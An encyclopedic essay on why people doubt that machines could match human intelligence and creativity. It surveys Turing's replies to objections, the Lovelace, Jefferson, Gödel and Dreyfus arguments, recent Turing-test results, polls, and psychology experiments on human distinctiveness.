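# Why people resist the idea that machines could match human intelligence and creativity

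## What people mean when they say a machine could never do it

Resistance to machine intelligence is the tendency to deny that a computer could match people at tasks that seem to require a mind, such as playing top-level chess, writing a poem worth reading or making art. It is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, was already answering such objections in 1950, and people still raise several of them even though computers can now do some of the things in dispute. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the reasons for this resistance. Some think the doubters are protecting a flattering picture of humanity, while others think the doubters are right. Campaigners such as PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, argue that the same resistance leads people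 to dismiss the danger these systems pose.

The disagreement is partly about words, because "a machine can't do that" can mean at least four things. One chess game and one poem are enough to show how they differ.

In New York on 11 May 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, resigned after 19 moves against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and lost their six-game match 3½ to 2½. In 2011, a student literary magazine at Duke University printed "For the Bristlecone Snag", a poem that begins "A home transformed by the lightning". Zackary Scholl, an undergraduate there, had submitted it without telling the editors that his program had produced it. The program followed rules that split a poem into stanzas, lines and phrases until it reached single words, which it picked at random from lists. Scholl disclosed the poem's origin in 2015.

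### Four claims in one sentence

A claim of inability is a prediction that no machine will ever perform a given task as well as people do. Before 1997, for example, some people said that no computer would ever beat the world chess champion. Decades of defeats for chess programs had made this look more likely, but one fair counterexample was enough to refute it, and Deep Blue's win provided one. A claim of inability can be refuted only if it specifies the task and the standard. "No machine will write a good poem" doesn't, because people can argue indefinitely about what counts as good. "No editor will unknowingly accept a machine's poem" is precise, and Scholl's program refuted it, but having one poem accepted by a student magazine falls far short of writing poetry as well as people do.

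A different claim is that the machine is merely imitating. People who make this claim accept that the machine performs the task but deny that any real intelligence, understanding or creativity lies behind the performance. Kasparov's defeat does not refute them. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person can accept that it won while holding that it was counting and Kasparov was thinking. Scholl's poem, if anything, supports the claim, since his program had no information about trees or lightning beyond the words' parts of speech.

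The evidence that would count against the claim depends on what people mean by it. Some predict that a machine that only imitates will fail on problems unlike any it has encountered before, so success on such problems is evidence against them. Others mean that the machine works in the wrong way internally, and testing that requires examining its inner workings. Others mean that the machine feels nothing, and there is no agreed test for that.

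Some people simply prefer human work. Many chess fans follow tournaments between people even though a phone can play better than any of the competitors. A reader who liked the bristlecone poem but lost interest on learning where it came from has made no mistake about machines, because the preference isn't a claim about machines. But people can be wrong about the reasons for their preferences, and evidence can show this. Suppose someone says she dislikes machine poems because they are flat. In a blind test, where people judge works without being told whether a person or a machine made them, she might like the machine's poems better. Flatness would then be the wrong explanation of her dislike, though she could still prefer poems by people.

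A moral objection is that it is wrong to make the thing, use it or pass it off as something else. Scholl's editors could fairly have complained that he deceived them. Writers complain that companies trained AI systems on their books without asking or paying, and illustrators complain that cheap machine-made pictures take their commissions. The facts relevant to these complaints concern consent, income and honesty. If a company bought a licence for every text it used, that would answer the complaint about consent but not the one about livelihoods. Better output would not weaken the moral objection, and may well strengthen it, because a better machine could take more of the work.

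A machine's win at chess refutes the claim that machines can't play well, but not the claim that they merely imitate thought, and it has no bearing on objections based on preference or morality. In conversation, people seldom say which objection they mean, and many hold two or three at once. So when a doubter's prediction fails and she keeps doubting, it is hard to tell whether she has changed her objection or meant something else from the start. The same uncertainty applies to the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

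### Two definitions of intelligence

The claim of inability and the claim of mere imitation rest on different ideas of what intelligence is. It is possible to define intelligence by what a system can do: if it solves the problems and holds up its end of the conversation, it is intelligent, whatever goes on inside. It is also possible to define intelligence by how the system does these things, or by what it is like to be the system, if it is like anything. (Mechanism and experience can come apart as well. A machine might reason much as people do and feel nothing.)

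Both ideas have awkward consequences. Judging intelligence only by performance implies that a thermostat has a trace of it, since it reliably achieves its one goal. If only inner workings counted, nobody could call a colleague intelligent without first examining her brain, but in practice people go by what she says and does.

Turing favored judging machines by their performance. Instead of asking whether machines can think, he proposed asking whether a judge, communicating only in text, can reliably tell a machine from a person. Programs failed this Turing test for decades. In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that a program had passed. Their judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side and then had to say which was the person. One of the programs was GPT-4.5, a language model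 from OpenAI, which is a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego recounts that the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Jones was restrained about what this meant. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, he called the test "a game about lying for the models" and remarked that they seem to be very good at it.

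The models that passed the test had done so in English, with American judges, and only with an elaborate prompt from the researchers. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tried to remove these advantages. They ran the test in Finnish, which has comparatively little text for a model to learn from and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms, and they let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a person. They predicted that the model would fail. In May 2026, 36 judges each put at least three questions to a hidden human and to the model, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of these judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 picked the model as the human and 3 were undecided.

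That is about as close to chance as 36 people can get, but 36 is a small sample. On the scale Segersven and Henttonen use, where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is chance, the result was 0.03. The spread they report is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges could have had a modest ability to spot the machine.

In the 58 rounds in which the judges decided by language, they scored −0.35, clearly worse than chance. One judge cited a missing comma and a slangy word form as the reason for a verdict. Presumably many judges believed that a machine could not write casual Finnish, and this led them to wrong verdicts. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings (0.14), and better still when they went by what they knew or presumed about the abilities and limits of language models (0.29, though from only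 24 rounds). Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the result depends on the judges as much as on the model. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

In an invited *Nature* Comment, which Johnson describes, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego use the definition by performance to argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They require breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each field. They don't require perfect accuracy or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either. They argue that models can be intelligent even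 though they state falsehoods with confidence, since people have false memories and are still considered intelligent. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost wholly through text and synthesized speech.

The comparison with false memories is fair up to a point. The one with Hawking is weaker, because he spent his youth walking about and handling things, and his illness took his movement but left his senses. Still, both replies work if intelligence is judged by performance. Someone who defines it by inner workings can accept the whole case and remain unconvinced. Critics of this kind call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine patterns from their training text without understanding any of it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors (and not the Bergen of the Turing test), concedes that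 researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. Without one, Chen's side can't show that the models understand. Nor can the critics show that the models only recombine patterns, because that is also a claim about the mechanism.

### What machines can do in late 2026

The record on performance is fairly clear. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at the board game Go since 2016. In conversation, the Finnish result extends the American one to a smaller language and to much longer exchanges. In mathematics, language models have reached at least the gold-medal standard of the olympiads, one of the marks that Chen and his colleagues set for their "expert" tier of evidence. For prose, researchers at Villanova University in Pennsylvania asked 1,682 adults to read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on the same themes.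 The readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing and better written, according to takoekino.pro's *Конец эпохи Гомера* (2026). The human stories set a reasonable standard, since they came from literary journals, as 24tv.ua's *Не такі вже й помиї* notes. In two further experiments, another 905 adults saw a pair of stories and guessed which one ChatGPT had written. About 40% guessed right in one experiment and 52% in the other, while random guessing would give 50%. None of this shows that ChatGPT can write a good novel. Deena Weisberg, a psychologist on the team, attributes the readers' preference to simpler prose that takes less effort to follow.

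### What the polls measure

The public is divided, and the split changes with the wording of the question. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a survey of 1,110 US adult citizens conducted between 16 and 20 July 2026. In it, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. The corresponding figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity. Respondents who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three abilities.

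These questions are about AI's ability today, so they don't quite measure whether people believe a machine could never do it; someone can answer "worse" now and expect to answer differently within months. The verb "think" is also a problem, because someone who believes that AI gives excellent answers without thinking has no obvious option to choose. The same poll's comparisons between AI and famous people are even harder to interpret, because Americans' answers about AI and Donald Trump depend heavily on what they think of Trump. Respondents also compared AI with themselves and, notably, more rated it above their own thinking than below it.

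In an earlier poll, *AI* (2026), YouGov asked 1,099 US adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April how much they trust AI to "create original ideas". Of these, 38% answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 52% answered not much or not at all. A respondent may distrust AI here because she thinks its ideas are bad (inability), that it only reshuffles other people's ideas (mere imitation) or that it steals them (a moral objection), and the percentages don't distinguish between these reasons.

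The poll wording closest to a plain claim that machines could never match humans comes from a YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, conducted for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". The match is slightly inexact, because a person could believe that AI will equal human intelligence without exceeding it. The figure is also a year old.

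### Four accounts of the resistance

There are four main explanations for why people keep believing that a machine could never match human intelligence or creativity, or keep objecting after they stop believing it. The most common is that they are protecting human specialness, the belief that human intelligence differs in kind from anything a machine or an animal could have. Many philosophers and some computer scientists reply that the doubt is sound because machines lack something that intelligence or creativity requires. A third explanation is that people change their standards in good faith. When a machine masters a task by brute calculation, they learn that the task needed less intelligence than they had supposed, and they revise their idea of intelligence. The fourth is that people care who made a thing, regardless of what machines can do, much as they care whether a painting is the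 original or a perfect copy.

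## The view that people resist because they want humans to be special

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, mockingly called one objection to thinking machines "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He admitted that people seldom say this openly, but he thought it affects most people who consider the question at all. In his view, they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer proof that humans are *necessarily* superior, because then humans couldn't lose their commanding position.

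Turing thought this feeling helped to explain the popularity of the religious objection that God gave souls only to humans. He also expected it to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think an objection based on this feeling was substantial enough to need refuting, and jokingly suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He had a point, because the objection gives no evidence that machines can't think. It reaches that conclusion only because it would be terrible if they could, which is a reason not to build them.

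In his 1951 BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". A machine that can think might think better than we do, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats could in theory supersede us too, he said, but nobody worries about it because people have lived beside them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

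Turing observed that speakers on this subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, being open to sex appeal or smoking a pipe. He said he couldn't offer this comfort because he believed there were no such limits on machines. If he was right about the custom, some predictions about what machines will never do are a way of reassuring people.

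Turing's talk mixes fear with hurt pride, but the two should lead people to act differently. Someone who is afraid that a machine might outwit her has good reason to find out whether it could, not to deny the possibility. Hurt pride explains the denial better. But Turing was relying only on his impressions, which psychologists did not start testing until decades later.

### The comparison with Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

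People who explain the resistance by pride often place it in a longer history. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, wrote in "A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis" (1917) that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus moved the Earth out of the center of the universe, Darwin gave humans animal ancestors, and psychoanalysis taught that people are not masters of their own minds, because much of what drives them is unconscious. The historian Bruce Mazlish added machines to the series in "The Fourth Discontinuity" (1967). He wrote that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed a supposed break in nature, and that the break between humans and machines remained. Mazlish thought people would have to give that one up as well.

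Turing used the same history more cautiously. He noted that in Galileo's time, people thought biblical verses about the sun standing still and the Earth never moving were enough to refute Copernicus. The argument looks futile now, but it made "a quite different impression" on people who lacked our knowledge. The example warns that a bad argument can seem convincing, even when nobody's pride is involved.

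People have been confidently wrong about humanity's place in nature, in ways that flattered them, so a claim of human uniqueness shouldn't get much credit just for seeming obvious. But the comparison is a weak basis for predictions about machines, because the list of blows includes only cases in which humans lost their special position. It leaves out, for example, the attempts by several research teams in the 1970s to show that language isn't unique to humans by teaching sign language to chimpanzees. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, concluded in 1979 that his chimpanzee, Nim, was mostly copying his teachers and not forming sentences.

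The story about Copernicus is also partly legend. The literary historian Dennis Danielson points out that medieval writers generally considered the center of the universe its lowest and least noble place, so moving the Earth away from it was hardly a demotion. Some of Copernicus's opponents had a good physical argument. If the Earth travels around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and astronomers didn't detect that shift until 1838.

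Anyone who reuses Freud's argument should be cautious because of how he used it. He was explaining why people rejected psychoanalysis, and he claimed that the obstacle was emotional, not intellectual. Many of his specific claims have since held up poorly, and some of the people whose resistance he attributed to wounded self-love had rejected his ideas because his evidence was poor.

### What people say after reading about clever machines

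Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two social psychologists then at Stanford University, tested this idea. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they began discussing it when AlphaGo, a computer program, was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that conversations about such milestones turned to what AI still couldn't do, as if people wanted to reassure themselves that nothing had changed. They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define the groups they belong to partly by contrast with other groups. If AI is now one of those other groups, people might respond to its progress by changing their idea of what makes someone human. Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023.

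The researchers first listed 20 attributes. Ten were traits they thought humans share with AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten were distinctive attributes, which people believe humans have and machines lack, such as morality, humor, love and personality. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI are of each. As expected, the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. But these people rated humans as more capable on all 20, including doing computations, which calculators do better than people. That incidental rating is closer to a denial of machine ability than anything in the main experiment, though the raters may have understood "computations" more broadly.

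In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", an article about advances in AI, or an article about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin had predicted that the AI readers would also rate the shared attributes lower, but they didn't. Later experiments tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether people would react the same way to any nonhuman thing described in human terms. In another experiment, the researchers simply told participants that AI was improving, and the ratings of distinctive attributes rose again.

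Santoro and Monin call this shift the "AI Effect", but it differs from the older AI effect, in which an ability stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. Their participants considered logic just as essential to being human after reading about AI. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two researchers compare their result to the way pocket calculators made mental algebra irrelevant as a sign of intelligence, which is an example of the older effect and doesn't match their data.

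Someone who gives more weight to love and morality when asked about humans isn't necessarily denying what machines can do. She could say that relationships are essential to being human and still expect AI to outdo people at every intellectual task. She might even give that answer because she expects this and has decided to value what will be left.

The shift can also happen without a sense of threat. Someone who has just read about the United States and is then asked what matters about Canada will probably mention ways the two countries differ. Similarly, an article about AI brings to mind something that reasons but doesn't love, so love stands out as a difference. Reading about trees gives people no reason to favor either logic or love, because trees have neither.

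These participants all took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Weifeng Xu and three colleagues at Beijing Normal University ran their experiments later, and their results look different. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined agency, which psychologists define as the capacity to think and act, as opposed to experience, the capacity to feel. In the first of three experiments, with 240 participants, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with examples such as a robot vacuum cleaner, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more essential to humans. The group that read about capable robots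 averaged 4.65, compared with 5.20 for the group that read about primitive robots and 5.01 for the group that read nothing. The gap between the two reading groups is 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

This looks like the downgrading of shared traits that Santoro and Monin predicted and did not find, but the two teams asked different questions. The Beijing scale ran from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"), so every answer compared the two. A participant who has just read that robots plan and communicate well may move toward the robot end because she now thinks planning matters a great deal to robots, even if her view of humans has not changed.

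The second experiment, with 350 participants, also measured distinctiveness threat, the sense that the line between one's own group and another is dissolving. People who had read about capable robots scored about a point higher (5.10 against 4.09). But *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* estimates that only about a fifth of the effect on the importance ratings (0.08 points out of 0.42) came through this sense of threat. The measure is also a poor indicator of pride. Participants rated how far they agreed, for example, that the differences between machines and humans have become "increasingly flimsy", and someone who welcomes that change could agree as readily as someone who dreads it.

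Xu and colleagues adapted their measure of threat from research on how robots look. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) showed people photographs of plainly mechanical robots, humanoids with a roughly human body, and androids that closely copy human appearance. In their first study, with 182 participants, people expected androids to do the most damage to humans and human identity, and mechanical robots the least. In the second, people also judged that androids did the most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, and this judgment statistically accounted for the damage they expected. The worry came from the robots' appearance, not from how much mind people attributed to them, so the finding may not apply to chess programs and poems, which have no humanlike appearance.

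Turing expected intellectual people to feel the threat more, but in the same research, participants with a university degree were no more worried about robots than the others. If the worry came from pride in humanity, people who think highly of humanity should presumably have reacted more strongly, but Ferrari and colleagues found no sign that they did. These results are only weak evidence against Turing's guesses, because both analyses were exploratory and concerned the appearance of robots.

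If people were simply guarding human uniqueness, meeting a capable machine should make them insist on it more. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that they insisted on it less. Their 133 participants rated their own capacities to act and to feel, and said how uniquely human these capacities are, both before and after reading ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. Afterwards they rated their own minds higher than before but considered agency and experience less uniquely human. pilyoung, a developmental psychologist who summarized the paper under the same title, suggests that a protective mechanism lets people play down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it directly with themselves. Perhaps so, but what these people protected was their opinion of themselves, and they gave ground on the species. (People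 may also answer differently the second time merely because they have already answered once.)

*AI-induced dehumanization* found that machines with social and emotional skills can make people see one another as less human. People attributed a somewhat humanlike mind to these machines, and their judgments of real people then fell toward the lower level of humanness they had given the machines. This led them to treat human employees worse. When a machine had abilities incompatible with being human, people contrasted it with humans instead. Someone who assumed that people want humans to be special would not predict the first reaction.

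The specialness account has the most support when it comes to creativity. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) describes AI as unsettling people's confidence in their unique position in the world, because many regard creativity as the essence of being human. The evidence comes mainly from label experiments, in which people like the same work less when they believe a machine made it. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that this drop was larger among people who believe that only humans can be creative, and interprets it as a defense of a shaken worldview. These people may be defending their belief, or they may just be applying it, since anyone who sincerely thinks that machines can't create will see less creativity in a picture she attributes to a machine.

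A more direct test would change people's motives while holding the machine's performance fixed. Researchers could reassure half of their participants about humanity's standing, then ask everyone to judge the same chess game or short story by a machine. If pride causes the denial, the reassured half should give the machine more credit. Santoro and Monin measured opinions about what humans are, and Ferrari and colleagues measured worry about robots, so neither result shows whether people who feel threatened refuse to admit what a machine has done.

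### Explanations that need no pride

Turing had another explanation for claims that machines can't do certain things. People have seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them useful for only one narrow purpose, and they unconsciously conclude that every machine must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. If this is why people doubt machines, experience with better ones should reduce the doubt. That fits YouGov's finding that people who use AI a lot rate its abilities higher, although people who already thought well of AI may be more likely to use it.

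A deeper explanation is intuitive dualism, the feeling that thought isn't physical. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Descartes' Baby* (2004) that people are natural dualists. On his account, from infancy they understand objects as solid things that move when pushed, and people as beings with goals and beliefs. Minds and bodies therefore feel like separate kinds of thing, even to adults who accept that the brain does the thinking. A computer is plainly an object, so the idea of a thinking computer seems confused. Someone could have this feeling without believing that humans rank above anything else.

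Intelligent aliens help to distinguish the desire to be special from dualism as explanations for the resistance. Such aliens would humble us at least as much as machines would, so people who want humans to be special have a motive to deny that they could exist. Dualists can accept them easily, because an alien could have a mind in the same way a human does. Audiences seem to accept brilliant aliens without much protest, which is mild evidence for the dualist explanation, though aliens may also be easier to accept because we haven't encountered any.

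Dualism has trouble explaining which abilities people deny to machines. Iris Berent, a cognitive scientist at Northeastern University, has found that people see thoughts as less bodily than sensations or emotions, and more likely to outlast the body. If dualism is why people doubt machines, they should find it hardest to believe that a machine can think. Yet Xu and colleagues confirmed in a preliminary survey that people credit robots with more capacity to think and act than to feel. A defender of the dualist explanation can reply that feelings, unlike thoughts, seem to need a living body. But if thoughts need no body, software might have them, and dualism would make thinking machines easier to believe in.

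In Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that people who imagine the mind as a kind of spirit in the body can easily imagine software as a spirit in the computer. He traces this to the old idea that language and intelligence raise humans above other animals. A chatbot has fluent language, so people identify with it more readily than with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On this view, belief in human specialness draws some people toward the idea of machine minds. If the same belief can lead one person to deny that a chatbot thinks and another to befriend it, we can't predict from the belief alone how someone will react.

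### The same quarrel about animals

Scientists who study animals have argued about human pride for much longer. "When the contrast was to animals," Monin told Simmons, "we pointed to our use of language, reason, and logic." Now that the contrast is with machines, people point to love and personality. This change can look like a search for whatever keeps humans on top, but people may also be answering two different questions correctly, since different traits distinguish a person from a dog and from a calculator.

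The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing, in advance of any evidence, to see humanlike traits in animals. Scientists had long warned against the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits where there are none. De Waal complained that they had come to fear it so much that they would call a chimpanzee's laughter "vocalized panting". He argued that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar too. That argument depends on shared ancestry, which language models don't have with us. They do learn from human writing, but that might make their processes resemble ours or only their sentences.

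Cameron Buckner, a philosopher of cognitive science, identified a different error, "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals against an exaggerated view of human abilities. For example, a critic might deny that an ape showed real intelligence because it solved a puzzle by associating a cue with a reward instead of by reasoning. But people given such puzzles often rely on association too, and then describe their choices as reasoned. Buckner has since applied the idea to AI. Researchers can check for this error without knowing the critic's motives, by giving humans the same test under the same conditions. If humans fail in the same way, the critic must either drop the standard or deny that humans are intelligent.

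### Whether a motive counts against a belief

Even if most doubters do want humans to be superior, their doubts could still be correct. A mother who thinks her daughter is the best pianist in a competition would think so however the girl played, so the jury learns nothing from her opinion. The daughter may still be the best, and the jury has to listen to find out. The same applies to motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true and find the arguments afterwards. Evidence that doubters reason this way is a good reason not to treat their number as evidence that machines lack intelligence, but it does not weaken their arguments.

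Believers in machine intelligence have motives too. Companies that sell AI earn more if customers think it is intelligent, and researchers who have spent their careers on it want to have succeeded. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may badly want it to understand her. It can also be flattering to accept a humbling truth that other people supposedly can't face. If a motive were enough to refute a belief, both sides would be wrong about whether machines can think, but one of them must be at least partly right.

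Turing's refusal to argue was therefore fair only to people whose sole reason for doubt is that they want humans to be special. He spent most of the second half of his paper answering the other objections one at a time.

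## The view that the doubters have sound arguments

The oldest objection on Turing's list came from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In the early 1840s, she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was describing one machine, on the evidence she had, but people have since turned her remark into a general rule that no computer can produce anything its programmers didn't put there.

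Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to object that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. But he thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who writes a program knows its rules but may not know what they will produce.

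Surprise is a weak test, since dice surprise people too. Turing gave a better reply when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He remarked that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Companies now make language models in roughly this way. Their programmers write the learning procedure, and the abilities come from training. A defender of Lovelace's rule can say that the originality then belongs to the people who wrote the training text. But Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". His question is a fair warning against setting a standard that people would fail, but it doesn't show that a machine's work departs as far from its sources as a good scientist's or poet's does.

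### Jefferson's sonnet

In *The mind of mechanical man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) asked for more than originality. He told the Royal College of Surgeons that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, not "by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fuse or be "charmed by sex". By this standard, a machine could write a magnificent sonnet and still be merely imitating.

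Turing replied that, in its extreme form, Jefferson's view makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, because the only way to be sure would be to be that person. People avoid this conclusion by "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing saw no reason not to extend the convention to a machine that earned it. He imagined an examiner asking the sonnet-writing machine whether comparing someone to a spring day would do as well as comparing them to a summer's day. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that a winter's day would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When he points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance".

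Language models can now answer questions about a sonnet for as long as the examiner likes. Teachers use such questioning to find out whether a pupil has merely memorized an answer, and a model that passes has done more than memorize. It hasn't shown that it feels anything. Turing's comparison with other people is also weaker than it looks, because we have more evidence about them than what they say. They have brains and bodies like ours, and they cry out when hurt before anyone has taught them to. A language model learned to talk about grief from people who had felt it, so it would probably talk about grief in much the same way whether or not it felt any. Jefferson can reasonably doubt that the machine feels without doubting that his neighbor does, and still agree that the sonnet was good.

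### Generalizing from the machines we know

Turing also collected predictions of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". His list included being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He observed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he attributed the claims to induction from the single-purpose machines people had seen.

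Turing thought many limits of the machines of his day came from the very small storage capacity of most of them, which engineers could increase. A machine that can store almost nothing can't behave in many different ways, and until shortly before he wrote, even a thousand digits of storage was rare.

A model's failures are poor evidence about what a machine can ever do, even though they reveal a good deal about that model. People still confuse the two because machines change faster than general impressions of them do, and someone who would be delighted to own a witty machine can make this mistake as easily as someone who dreads the idea. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, one commenter cited scores of 2% to 14% on a hard academic test as evidence of how far AI had to go. Another pointed out that the figures were already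 out of date. A third described models that drew a good possum but put the label "ear" on its foot. Someone replied that developers had typically trained the image components separately and then attached them, so the fault was probably one of engineering. Optimists make the same kind of inference from current machines when they assume that recent progress will continue at its present rate.

Turing noticed that when he described how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things, his listeners weren't much impressed, because they felt that any mechanical method was "really rather base". He concluded that they often had Jefferson's objection in mind all along.

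### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem that some philosophers have used to argue that no machine can equal a mind. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that F proves G, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. F therefore doesn't prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

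J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, applied this to minds in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). A computer that follows fixed rules corresponds to a formal system. If someone claims that a particular computer is equivalent to Lucas's mind, Lucas can construct the sentence G for that computer and see that it is true, though the computer can't prove it. He can therefore do something the computer can't. Since he could repeat this with any computer, he concluded that minds are not machines.

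The gap in Lucas's argument is the condition "if F is consistent". He knows that G is true only if he knows that F is consistent. Without that knowledge he gets no further than the machine, because F can also prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". F can't prove its own consistency. To do better, Lucas would have to know that the machine's rules never lead to a contradiction, and rules complex enough to match a human mind might be far too complex for any person to check. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this point in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

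Human minds may not be consistent either. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a program can also retract a claim. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of a discussion at Manchester in October 1949, Turing described a machine that reaches a contradiction and goes back to look for what led to it. When Jefferson asked whether human beings do this, Turing said that mathematicians do.

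At the same meeting, the mathematician Max Newman observed that a definite rule generates the Gödel sentences, so a machine can produce them too. He thought a more interesting question was whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, and that only experiments could answer such questions. Even if Lucas were right, his argument would imply only that machines fail to recognize certain truths of arithmetic, which is no reason to expect them to write poetry badly.

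*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a different claim of impossibility, that an artificial general intelligence would require modeling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. Opponents answer that brains are physical and that a computer can in principle compute whatever a physical system does. Some of them cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. These theorems establish only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The original claim also has a gap, because a machine might match people's performance without modeling a brain, just as an aircraft flies without modeling a bird.

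### Skill that doesn't follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, became famous for his remarks on chess programs, but his theory covered every kind of skill. Early AI researchers wrote programs as explicit facts and rules, and many assumed that human experts follow such rules without noticing. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later in *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, Dreyfus argued that beginners rely on rules and stop using them as they become experts. A learner driver follows rules such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice, she responds to the whole situation, including the sound of the engine and the wet road, in ways she couldn't write down. Adding more rules to a program wouldn't reproduce this skill, because each rule would need another rule about when to apply it. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their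 bodies, purposes and life among other people make the relevant things stand out.

Turing had discussed a similar argument in 1950. A driver may have rules for red and green lights, he wrote, but none for a fault that shows both together. He agreed that no set of rules could cover every eventuality, but he separated "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that apply to a person's body. The driver's brain obeys the laws of behaviour even when she has no rule of conduct to follow, so she could still be some sort of machine. Our failure to find such laws doesn't show that there are none. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to new numbers from those it had already given.

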